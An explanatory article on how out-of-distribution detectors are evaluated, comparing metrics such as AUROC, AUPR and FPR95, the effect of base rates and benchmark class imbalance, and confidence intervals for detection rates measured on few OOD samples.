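# Evaluating out-of-distribution detectors when few out-of-distribution samples are available

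## How is an out-of-distribution detector normally tested, and on how much data?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier trained only on handwritten digits returns a digit even when its input is a letter, a photograph or static, often with great confidence. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to such a classifier and found that the probability it assigned to its predicted digit averaged 91%.

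An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector works alongside a model and flags suspicious inputs so that a person can review them or the system can switch to a safe fallback. In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution the developers built the model for, and OOD data come from any other distribution. In computer security, ID data usually means benign activity or known classes of attack, and OOD data means new kinds of attack.

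Researchers compare detectors on benchmarks, most of which supply thousands of OOD samples. Someone testing a detector on real, novel attacks may have only a few dozen. When OOD samples are that scarce, detectors might actually perform worse, or the measurements might just become less trustworthy. Determining which is true requires some familiarity with the ordinary test and the numbers it produces.

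### Ten scored inputs

A detector gives every input x an out-of-distribution (OOD) score S(x), which is higher when the input looks more likely to be OOD. (Some methods compute a confidence that runs the other way; flipping the sign fixes that.) Someone then chooses a threshold λ. The detector flags x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and accepts it as in-distribution (ID) if S(x) < λ. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark covering nearly 40 detection methods, gives the rule in this form.

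Suppose a tester runs ten images past a digit classifier with a detector attached. Six are digits, so ID, and four are letters, so OOD. Sorted by score, they come out like this:

| OOD score | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | letter | letter | digit | letter | digit | letter | digit | digit | digit | digit |

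With the threshold at 0.50, the detector flags four images, of which three are letters and one is a digit. Its detection rate, the share of OOD inputs that it flags, is 3 out of 4, or 75%, so its miss rate is 25%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of ID inputs that it flags, is 1 out of 6, or about 17%. Its precision, the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, also happens to be 3 out of 4.

A higher threshold would give fewer false alarms but more misses, so a miss rate means little without the corresponding false-alarm rate. FPR95 is the miss rate at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, which leaves a false-alarm rate of 5%. Accepting five of the six digits gives 83%, so the tester has to accept all six to reach at least 95%. The one unusual digit, which scored 0.70, therefore determines the threshold, which has to be just above that score. The detector then misses the letters at 0.60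 and 0.35, so FPR95 is 50%.

AUROC does away with the threshold. It is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(S(OOD) > S(ID)) + ½ P(S(OOD) = S(ID))

Four letters and six digits make 24 pairs. The letters at 0.90 and 0.80 each score higher than all six digits, the one at 0.60 scores higher than five, and the one at 0.35 scores higher than four. The letter therefore scores higher in 21 of the 24 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.875. AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. This area equals the pairwise probability. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

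Because AUROC averages over all thresholds, it can be high even when the detector does badly at the threshold used in practice. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) tested a well-known detector called ODIN on a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. When the out-of-distribution images came from TinyImageNet, another collection of small photographs, AUROC was 99.1%, and the detector missed 4.3% of them at the threshold that gave 5% false alarms. When they were photographs of house numbers, AUROC was still 89.9%, but the detector missed 50.9% of them at the same threshold.

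AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds, but it uses precision, the share of flagged inputs that belong to the class being sought. AUPR-out treats OOD inputs as that class. Going down the list from the highest score, the precision at each letter is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, which averages 0.85. AUPR-in treats ID inputs as the class to find, and the same procedure starting from the lowest score gives 0.93. A random guesser would get about 0.40 and 0.60 on these ten images because 40% of them are letters. Unlike AUROC, AUPR depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are OOD.

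The remaining measure is detection accuracy, the share of inputs the detector puts on the right side of the threshold. At a threshold of 0.50, it is 8 out of 10. Many papers report an error instead, but define it differently. In *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018), DeVries and Taylor average the false-alarm rate and the miss rate, and use the threshold that gives the lowest average. On the ten images, that lowest error is 17%, at a threshold of 0.35, where the detector catches every letter and wrongly flags two digits. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), the paper that introduced ODIN, Liang, Li and Srikant use the same average but fix the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. On the ten images, that threshold is just above 0.70, and the error is 25%. Weighting the two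 rates equally assumes that ID and OOD inputs are equally likely to appear in the test set, as Liang and colleagues state.

### Which class is "positive"?

The terms "true positive" and "false positive" are confusing in this field because researchers disagree about which class is positive. In security, the positive is normally the thing to detect, so a false positive is a false alarm. Liang and colleagues instead call ID images positive. When they report that ODIN cut the false positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%, they mean that ODIN accepts 4.3% of OOD images as ID. A security engineer skimming the abstract could easily mistake these figures for false alarm rates.

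In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (2018), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich treat OOD inputs as positive, so their false positive rate is the share of ID inputs that raise a false alarm when the detector catches a given percentage of the OOD inputs. In the ten-image example, the detector must catch all four letters to catch at least 95% of them. This requires a threshold of 0.35, which also flags two of the six digits. The same detector on the same data therefore has an "FPR at 95% TPR" of 33% under this convention and 50% when ID inputs are treated as positive.

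| Term in a paper | If ID is positive | If OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR) | Share of ID inputs accepted | Detection rate |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
| FPR at 95% TPR | Miss rate when 95% of ID inputs pass (50% in the example) | False-alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs (33%) |
| AUPR with no suffix | AUPR-in (0.93) | AUPR-out (0.85) |
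| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |

AUROC is the same whether ID or OOD is the positive class, because swapping the classes and flipping the sign of the scores leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged. The other metrics depend on which class is positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that the "FPR@95" columns in two prominent works, the first OpenOOD benchmark and the paper on the ViM detector, contain different quantities. The convention also changed within the OpenOOD project. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) took ID as positive in *OpenOOD*, and Zhang and colleagues switched to OOD for version 1.5.

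A few papers mix the two conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, treats OOD samples as positive but defines FPR@95 as the false positive rate when 95% of the ID data is correctly classified. Read literally, that definition would give 5% for every detector. The reported averages range from 12% to 93%, so they must be miss rates. From here on, FPR95 means the miss rate, whichever convention the original paper uses.

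### The standard protocol

Most benchmarks still follow the procedure that Hendrycks and Gimpel used in 2016. They trained a classifier on the training split of one public dataset, then used that dataset's test split as ID data and other public datasets as OOD data. For example, they tested their digit classifier on handwritten characters, typeface letters, black-and-white versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs, and two kinds of random noise. Their OOD score was simply the largest probability the classifier assigned to any known class, with a low value suggesting that the input was OOD.

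Liang and colleagues used the same procedure for CIFAR-10 and the 100-class CIFAR-100, with OOD images from TinyImageNet and two scene datasets, LSUN and iSUN, plus synthetic noise. They also held out 1,000 images from each OOD dataset to tune ODIN's settings. Zhang and colleagues list this among the field's bad practices, because the developer can tune the detector on the same kind of OOD data used in the test. In OpenOOD v1.5, the OOD images used for tuning, and any used in training, come from different classes than the OOD test images.

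Version 1.5 also pairs each ID dataset with several OOD datasets and sorts them into near-OOD, which resembles the ID data and is hard to detect, and far-OOD, which is easier. For CIFAR-10, the near group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and the far group contains images of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the team found the categories too varied to sort by meaning, so it grouped the datasets by how well detectors performed on them. In the usual benchmark, each pairing of an ID dataset with an OOD dataset is a separate test with its own scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues object that the threshold may change from one pairing to the next, whereas a deployed detector has to use a single threshold for all inputs.

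In open-set recognition, a neighbouring field, the developer trains on some of a dataset's classes and tests on all of them, so the left-out classes serve as the OOD data. Yang and colleagues include four such benchmarks. One splits CIFAR-10 into six known and four unknown classes, and another splits TinyImageNet into 20 known and 180 unknown classes.

### Are OOD test sets as large as ID test sets?

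The table below compares the numbers of OOD and ID samples in the main image benchmarks and one medical benchmark, to check whether they are about equal, as people often say. It includes NINCO, a set of 5,879 OOD images in 64 classes for ImageNet-1K. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) assembled NINCO in *In or Out?* and inspected every image themselves because many popular OOD sets contained ID objects.

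| ID dataset and benchmark | ID test inputs | OOD test set | OOD inputs | OOD inputs per ID input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues | 10,000 | TinyImageNet, LSUN or noise | 10,000 each | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, Liang and colleagues | 10,000 | iSUN | 8,925 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, OpenOOD v1.5 | 9,000 | TinyImageNet | about 7,800 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, OpenOOD v1.5 | 9,000 | Textures | 5,640 | 0.6 |
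| CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, OpenOOD v1.5 | 9,000 | Places365 | about 35,200 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 | 45,000 | SSB-hard | 49,000 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 | 45,000 | OpenImage-O | about 15,900 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 | 45,000 | iNaturalist | 10,000 | 0.2 |
| ImageNet-1K, OpenOOD v1.5 | 45,000 | NINCO | 5,879 | 0.1 |
| MIDOG (tumour tissue), OpenMIBOOD | 251 | Average of all shifted and OOD sets | 6,110 | 24 |
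| PhaKIR (surgical video), OpenMIBOOD | 427 | Average of all shifted and OOD sets | 25,350 | 59 |
| OASIS-3 (brain scans), OpenMIBOOD | 181 | Average of all shifted and OOD sets | 595 | 3.3 |
| OASIS-3 (brain scans), OpenMIBOOD | 181 | CHAOS (abdominal scans) | 18 | 0.1 |

The rounded figures are the full size of the source dataset, as given by Yang and colleagues or Bitterwolf and colleagues, minus the images that Zhang and colleagues removed or kept for tuning. TinyImageNet, for instance, drops from 10,000 images to 7,797. The rows for Liang and colleagues show sizes before they set aside 1,000 images for tuning, so their tests used slightly fewer. CHAOS has 20 scans, of which 90% are used for testing. The medical averages include "shifted" sets, such as brain scans from a different scanner, which have the same classes as the ID data and differ only in how the images look.

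The CIFAR benchmarks of 2017 use equal numbers of in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) test images, almost by accident, because CIFAR, TinyImageNet and LSUN each come with 10,000 test images. *Are Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Effective on Large-Scale Datasets?* (2019) describes deliberately balanced test sets of exactly 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD samples, each drawn evenly across the classes. SSB-hard is also close in size to the ImageNet-1K test set.

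OOD test sets are often larger than the ID sets, though, and have been from the beginning. Hendrycks and Gimpel report each AUPR alongside the value a random detector would get, which is roughly the share of test inputs that belong to the positive class. For CIFAR-10 against a large collection of scenes, the shares are 33% ID and 67% OOD, or two scenes for every correctly classified CIFAR image. When they pool all the OOD sets for their digit classifier, OOD inputs make up 80% of the test. The imbalance is much larger in the medical benchmarks. PhaKIR has 427 ID test frames, all from a single operation, and tens of thousands of OOD frames from other sources. Gutbrod and colleagues note this imbalance.

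Other OOD sets are smaller than the ID sets they are tested against. Of the four ImageNet-1K OOD sets in OpenOOD v1.5 other than SSB-hard, three have between an eighth and about a third as many images as the ID set. ImageNet-O, another OOD set for ImageNet-1K, has only 2,000 images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used one OOD example for every five ID examples in all the experiments in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. The proportion was lower still in one of Hendrycks and Gimpel's news classification tasks, where OOD stories made up 4.5% of the test set, or about one in 22.

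So the claim is wrong as a general description, and the ratio may be the wrong thing to look at. NINCO is small next to the ImageNet-1K test set, yet it has nearly 6,000 images, far more than any collection of a few dozen attacks. In the table, only CHAOS has an OOD set that small, though OASIS-3 has a second tiny one drawn from 30 heart scans. The medical benchmarks also have few ID scans. With 181 ID scans, the 5% that may raise a false alarm comes to nine scans, and the position of the FPR95 threshold depends on those nine however many OOD images there are.

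### How the field came to test this way

Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 recent papers from the leading machine-learning and computer-vision conferences and charted which OOD datasets each had paired with which ID dataset. They found no consistent pattern. Papers with the same ID data often used different OOD data, which makes their scores hard to compare, and several used data that the team considered unrealistic or flawed. These problems persisted after the first OpenOOD release. Papers on open-set recognition were more consistent in their choice of datasets, but the datasets were small. The chart doesn't include how many images each paper took from each dataset, so it can't be used to tell how often ID and OOD sets match in size.

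They call taking other datasets with different visual categories "the simplest practice", and convenience probably explains most of what the table shows. A public dataset is already collected and sorted into classes, with a test split of whatever size its creators chose. Building a dataset for the purpose is slower. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues had to research every class and inspect every image, and they concede that even then there is no way to draw a random sample from everything a model might meet in use. If no OOD set can be representative, researchers have a strong reason to use one they can simply download.

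The preference for equal classes is harder to document, but the metrics give a reason for it. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that a detector can reach high accuracy on imbalanced data by always guessing the more common class. With equal classes, that strategy gets only 50% accuracy. A random guesser's AUPR is then also 50%, whichever class is positive, so every column in a results table has the same reference point. An error rate that weights the two classes equally is then also just the share of inputs misclassified. Equal classes make the table easier to read, but they don't reflect deployment well. In the clinic, as Gutbrod and colleagues observe, a model mostly sees the kind of data it was built for, and OOD inputs are rare.

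## Which scores depend on the proportion of OOD samples?

Most benchmarks have unequal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, so it matters which scores would change with the proportion even if the detector stayed the same. To test this with the ten-image example, suppose the tester keeps the four letters but adds nine copies of every digit, making 60 digits instead of six. Every image keeps its score, and the threshold stays at 0.50.

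| Measure | 4 letters, 6 digits | 4 letters, 60 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 75% | 75% |
| False-alarm rate | 17% | 17% |
| FPR95 | 50% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Precision | 75% | 23% |
| F1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Detection accuracy | 80% | 83% |
| AUPR-out | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| AUPR-in | 0.93 | 0.99 |

The detection rate is a share of the letters and the false-alarm rate is a share of the digits, so adding digits changes neither. FPR95 uses the digits only to set the threshold, then measures the share of letters below it. AUROC is the share of letter-digit pairs in which the letter scores higher. That was 21 of 24 pairs and is now 210 of 240, which is the same share. With fresh random samples instead of copies, the scores would vary, more so in small sets, but the expected AUROC and the expected miss rate at a given threshold would stay the same.

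Precision puts both classes into one fraction. The detector still flags three letters, but it now flags ten digits alongside them instead of one. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, an average that stays low if either one is low, so it falls too. Detection accuracy is the detection rate and the share of ID inputs accepted, each weighted by how common its class is. (Error rates that weight the two classes equally don't have this problem.)

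### The formula for precision

Let π be the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. Out of N inputs, πN are OOD, and the detector flags dπN of them. The other (1 − π)N are ID, and it flags f(1 − π)N of those. Precision is the OOD share of everything flagged:

precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The test set size N cancels out, so the ratio of expected real alarms to expected false alarms is the same for 200 inputs as for 200,000 if both sets have the same proportion of OOD samples.

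A detector with d = 0.95 and f = 0.05 has an FPR95 of 5%, which would be a very good result on most benchmarks.

| OOD inputs per ID input | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a detector that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1 | 95% | 0.95 | 95% | 50% |
| 1 per 100 | 16% | 0.27 | 95% | 99% |
| 1 per 10,000 | 0.19% | 0.004 | 95% | 99.99% |

In the last row, the detector wrongly flags 500 of the 10,000 ID inputs and correctly flags the single OOD input 95% of the time. For half of all flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.0095%, which is more than 500 times lower.

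Accuracy stays at 95% only because this detector is equally accurate on both classes. A detector with d = 0.60 and f = 0.01 has an accuracy of 79.5% when the classes are the same size and 98.6% when there is one OOD input per 100 ID inputs, although it misses 40% of the OOD inputs in both cases.

AUPR averages precision over thresholds, so it moves with the base rate as well. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove a pair of formulas that show the difference from AUROC. With OOD as the positive class, they are:

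AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPR-out = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t) / q(t)]

Here t is the score of a randomly chosen OOD input, f(t) is the false-alarm rate with the threshold at that score, and q(t) is the share of all inputs, ID and OOD, that the detector flags at that threshold. E means the average over OOD inputs. In the ten-image example, the false-alarm rates at the four letters' scores are 0, 0, 1/6 and 2/6, which average 0.125, so the AUROC is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875. This calculation doesn't use the base rate, but the formula for AUPR-out includes it twice, once as 1 − π and again inside q(t), since the share of inputs flagged depends on how many of them are OOD.

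### The base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection

People tend to find the fall from 95% to 0.19% surprising because they judge an alarm by the quality of the test and forget how rare the target is. This mistake is called the base-rate fallacy. Stefan Axelsson applied it to intrusion detection, the monitoring of computer systems for attacks, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and its journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000).

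Axelsson starts with a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being sick. He then imagines a small site with a few tens of workstations that logs a million audit records a day. The site has two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate of intrusion records is 2 in 100,000.

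If the detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, its precision is about two-thirds. Lowering the detection rate to 70% reduces precision only to 58%. Raising the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 instead reduces precision to about 2%. The false-alarm rate therefore affects precision far more than the detection rate does, and Axelsson concludes that it is the limiting factor in an intrusion detector's usefulness.

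The operator learns very little when no alarm sounds. The chance that the activity is benign is then close to 100%, but that would be true with almost any detector, because 99.998% of the records are benign.

Axelsson acknowledges that these figures rest on assumptions. He had no good data on how often intrusions occur, and he found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings are false. He also raises an objection that is relevant to OOD detection. Some anomaly detectors look for a change in who is using an account, and a stolen account may produce suspicious activity for days, so the intrusion isn't a single rare event. But the calculation does apply to attacks that end before the system has had time to observe the intruder,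 as many network attacks do.

FPR95 fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%, so a system that sees a million benign events a day would raise 50,000 false alarms. Checking them at one minute each would occupy about 100 people for a full eight-hour shift. If the staff can handle 100 false alarms a day, the figure Axelsson uses as a ceiling, the system needs a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, 500 times lower. FPR95 doesn't measure how many attacks a detector would catch at that rate.

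AUROC is hardly more helpful, because false-alarm rates from 0 to 0.01% take up one ten-thousandth of the horizontal axis of the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector could miss every attack in that range and still have an AUROC of 0.9999.

A low base rate also makes it harder to decide how to respond to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every signal is expensive because most are false, but ignoring them makes the system useless. The paper proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise.

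The operator needs to know π to calculate any of these values, but usually doesn't. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), a theoretical study of when OOD detection is possible, assumes that the developer has no OOD data and therefore no information about the proportion of OOD samples. It notes that in the real world this proportion could be anything from zero up to, but not including, one. An operator can still try several plausible values of π in the formula. The proportion in a benchmark's test set isn't a plausible value unless somebody chose it to match the setting where the detector will be used.

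### Risk also depends on how many inputs arrive

Precision depends on the proportion of inputs that are OOD but not on the total number of inputs. The total matters a great deal, however, to someone who fears a single serious failure. Suppose one input in 10,000 is OOD and the detector misses 5% of those, or one input in 200,000 overall. With the same detector and base rate, the chance of at least one miss is about 0.5% over 1,000 inputs and more than 99% over a million, where five misses are expected.

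Vasiliuk (2025), in *On Risk Assessment for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, shows that OOD performance depends on both the rate of outliers and the number of inputs the model processes. Researchers usually try to reduce the average OOD risk, but he argues that an average can hide a single serious incident, which can be enough to destroy trust in a model. He proposes assessing the expected maximum risk within a limited number of inputs, which is roughly how bad the worst case in a batch of that size is likely to be.

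His analysis also identifies conditions under which OOD detection is redundant. He argues that once a model is robust enough to OOD inputs, effort is better spent on its performance on ID data, and he finds that ID errors often make up most of the total risk on popular computer-vision benchmarks. For example, if a classifier gets 5% of its ID inputs wrong and one input in 10,000 is OOD, a million inputs produce about 50,000 ID errors and at most 100 OOD errors. The OOD errors would have to be about 500 times as harmful on average to matter as much. In security they might be, since an OOD input may be an attack designed to do damage.

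### Two published results affected by unequal sets

Gutbrod and colleagues attribute strange AUPR values in their medical benchmarks to class imbalance, since OOD inputs usually outnumber ID inputs. Even if the detector accepts only a small share of the OOD inputs as ID, they are numerous relative to the real ID inputs, which lowers AUPR-in. AUPR-out rises because almost anything the detector flags will be OOD. They see the effect most clearly in the surgical-video benchmark, PhaKIR, on two OOD sets taken from collections of about 74,000 and 182,000 frames. Their claim that imbalance affects recall in a similar way is mistaken, because recall is the share of one class that the detector gets right and doesn't depend on the size of the other class.

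Their remedy is to report the harmonic mean of AUPR-in and AUPR-out, which is low if either is low. But this mean still depends on the proportion of OOD samples. A random guesser's AUPR-out is π and its AUPR-in is 1 − π, so its harmonic mean is 2π(1 − π). This is 50% when the classes are equal in size. For a set of average size, it is about 36% in their brain-scan benchmark, 8% in the tumour benchmark and 3% in PhaKIR.

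On the near-OOD sets, Hendrycks and Gimpel's largest-probability detector has an average AUROC of 53%, which is slightly better than guessing. Its average harmonic mean on the same sets is 37%, which a reader who expects chance to be 50% could easily misread as worse than guessing.

*An Upper Bound for the Distribution Overlap Index and Its Applications* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2022) provides a second example. Its detector measures how similar an input is to a small collection of ID samples, using an upper bound on the overlap index, which is the area that two probability distributions have in common. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and five OOD sets, this detector had the highest average AUROC, 96.1%, while the four other detectors reached 90.5% to 92.3%. But it had the lowest average AUPR, 96.2%, compared with about 98% for each of the others.

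Fu and colleagues point out that the OOD sets differ greatly in size from the ID set, and say that their detector has the higher AUPR on balanced data. The table they cite for this does show a complete reversal, with 95.4% for their detector and between 60.5% and 76.4% for the others, but it covers a different task, backdoor detection. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that the model misclassifies any image containing a trigger, such as a particular pair of sunglasses. The detector has to separate images with the trigger from clean ones. The data, the models and some of the rival methods are different, so the reversal can't be attributed to balance alone.

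The sizes of the OOD sets don't fully support the explanation either. A later paper, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), lists them. Two of the five sets have 10,000 images, the same as the CIFAR-10 test set, and a third has slightly fewer. Only the textures, with about half as many images as the test set, and the house numbers, with 26,032, clearly differ from it in size.

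The original comparison seems to have another problem. The share of inputs flagged, q(t), can't exceed 1, so the formulas from McDermott and colleagues imply that AUPR can't exceed 1 − (1 − π)(1 − AUROC), where π is now the share of whichever class counts as positive. One of the rivals, which scores images by their Mahalanobis distance from the ID data, has an AUROC of 86.15% on one of the 10,000-image sets. With equal classes, its AUPR could be at most 93.1%. The reported 97.05% would need at least 3.7 positive inputs for every negative one.

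The new detector scores 96.6% for both AUROC and AUPR on that set, which is consistent with equal numbers of ID and OOD images. The other detectors' AUPR values most likely come from a different mix, perhaps because their original code samples the test data differently. A mix of five ID images per OOD image, with ID as the positive class, would fit those values. If the mixes do differ, the AUPR column compares detectors at different base rates, and the new detector's last place in it is weak evidence that it performs worse. The AUROC column isn't affected, because AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate.

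### Is AUPR better when OOD inputs are rare?

Many researchers say that AUROC is too optimistic when one class is rare and that AUPR should replace it. The first claim has merit. When ID inputs vastly outnumber OOD inputs, a false-alarm rate of 5% looks small on the ROC curve but means that nearly every alarm is false. AUPR reflects this because it is computed from precision, the fraction of alarms that are correct.

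McDermott and colleagues dispute the conclusion. They used a language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that AUPR is the better measure under class imbalance. They found that papers often make this claim without a citation or cite works that don't argue for it. They argue that AUROC and AUPR differ in which of a detector's mistakes they weight most heavily, and that the right weighting depends on what the detector is for, not on how rare the positives are.

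McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as two adjacent inputs in the ranking that are in the wrong order. The ten-image example has two mistakes, where a digit at 0.70 sits just above a letter at 0.60 and a digit at 0.40 sits just above a letter at 0.35. Swapping either pair raises AUROC from 21/24 to 22/24. Swapping the upper pair raises AUPR-out from 0.854 to 0.917, but swapping the lower pair raises it only to 0.888. McDermott and colleagues prove that every such correction adds the same amount to AUROC, while AUPR gains more from corrections nearer the top.

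A security team that can investigate only the 20 most suspicious events each day needs those 20 to be real attacks. Mistakes near the top of the list therefore matter most, and AUPR-out gives them more weight. But if a single missed attack would be a disaster, the low-scoring attacks matter most, and AUPR-out gives those the least weight. McDermott and colleagues say that when misses do much more harm than false alarms, a metric should favour fixing the low-scoring mistakes, however imbalanced the classes are. When nobody knows how a detector will be used, they see no reason to value one correction above another, which favours AUROC.

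They also warn that AUPR can disadvantage groups in which positives are rarer. In a simulation, they mixed a group with 5% positives and another with 1%, and repeatedly made whichever change to the ranking raised the chosen metric most. Optimizing AUROC improved the detector for both groups, while optimizing AUPR helped the group with more positives far more and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the detector worse for the other group. Tests on four real datasets gave mixed results where the two groups had similar rates of positives, but showed the same pattern where the rates were further apart.

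A detector that monitors two networks could have the same problem if one network suffers far more attacks and the developer tunes the detector for AUPR-out. However, the formal proof doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that scores in the group with few positives are accurate probabilities, and OOD scores usually aren't.

The two sides are partly concerned with different decisions. Someone deciding whether a detector is good enough to deploy is right not to trust a high AUROC. Switching to AUPR doesn't solve that problem, because a benchmark's AUPR describes precision at the benchmark's base rate. On a test set with equal classes, it can be just as optimistic as AUROC. Someone choosing between two detectors tested on the same data has the same base rate for both, and there McDermott and colleagues have the better argument that rarity alone is no reason to prefer AUPR. For the deployment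 decision, the detection rate at a false-alarm rate the staff can handle is more informative than AUROC or AUPR. A tester can measure both rates on a test set with any class proportions, then use the precision formula to calculate precision at base rates that seem plausible.

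## How uncertain is a result measured on a few OOD samples?

A tester with 20 real attacks can measure a detection rate and put it into the precision formula, but another 20 attacks would probably give a different rate. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold misses 10% of attacks of a given kind, and the tester draws 20 of them at random. The expected number of misses is two, but there is a 12% chance of none and a 4% chance of five or more, so the tester could measure a miss rate of 0% or 25% for the same detector.

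The measured miss rate would still average 10% over many such draws, but each result is less reliable than one from a large sample. The difference in reliability is easy to calculate.

### The standard error of a miss rate

Score each missed input as 1 and each caught input as 0, so that the miss rate is the average of the scores. If the true miss rate is p, a single score has a variance of p − p², as Nicholls (2014) shows in *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling*. Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, and the square root of the result is the standard error, which is roughly the typical gap between the measured rate and the true one:

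SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For a true miss rate of 10%, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with 20 OOD samples, 3.0 with 100, 1.2 with 655 and 0.3 with 10,000. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many.

### Intervals for small samples

The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, is the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If many testers drew their own samples, about 95% of their intervals should contain the true rate. The Wald interval assumes that measured rates follow a bell curve, and it uses the measured rate in place of the unknown p. Both approximations work well with thousands of samples. With 20, the measured rate can only be 0%, 5%, 10% and so on, and the results cluster near zero. A tester who sees no misses calculates a standard error of zero.

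If the true miss rate is 10%, a 95% Wald interval from 20 OOD samples contains it only about 88% of the time. If the true rate is 1%, coverage falls to 18%, because 82% of sets of 20 samples have no misses and give an interval of 0% to 0%. *MCPA* (2019), a paper on program analysis, found coverage of only 10% for small rates in its experiments. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

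The Wilson interval keeps the unknown p inside the standard error. It contains every value of p that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors from the measured rate p̂. Solving this condition, which is a quadratic equation, gives the two limits:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) explains that the midpoint is a weighted average of the measured rate and one half. This has the same effect as adding about four imaginary inputs to the test, half of them missed and half caught. They shift the result noticeably when there are 20 real inputs but hardly at all when there are 10,000.

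The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. If a detector misses k of n OOD samples, the lower limit is the miss rate at which k or more misses would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the rate at which k or fewer would have that chance. *Best Agent Identification for General Game Playing* (2025) gives these limits as beta distribution quantiles, which statistical software can calculate directly. The lower limit is the 2.5% quantile of Beta(k, n − k + 1), and the upper limit is the 97.5% quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

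| Misses in 20 | Measured miss rate | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.1% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 | 5% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.9% to 23.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 2 | 10% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 2.8% to 30.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 6.0% to 44.0% | 11.2% to 46.9% | 8.7% to 49.1% |

95% Clopper-Pearson intervals contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and usually more often. With 20 samples and a true miss rate of 10%, they contain it 98.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Wilson intervals. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) describes Clopper-Pearson as overly conservative except in large samples, and cites earlier advice to use Wilson or a similar interval for small samples. But *MCPA* found that only Clopper-Pearson guaranteed the stated coverage. Wilson is a sensible choice for describing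 a detector's measured performance, but Clopper-Pearson is safer if someone will treat the upper limit as a guarantee.

Bootstrapping, another popular method, has the same weakness as the Wald interval. The tester repeatedly resamples the test data, with replacement, and measures how much the score varies. If the detector caught all 20 attacks, every resample will also contain 20 caught attacks, so the interval has no width. Anglin proposes adding a few imaginary successes and failures before resampling. This method also works for F1, which has no simple interval formula.

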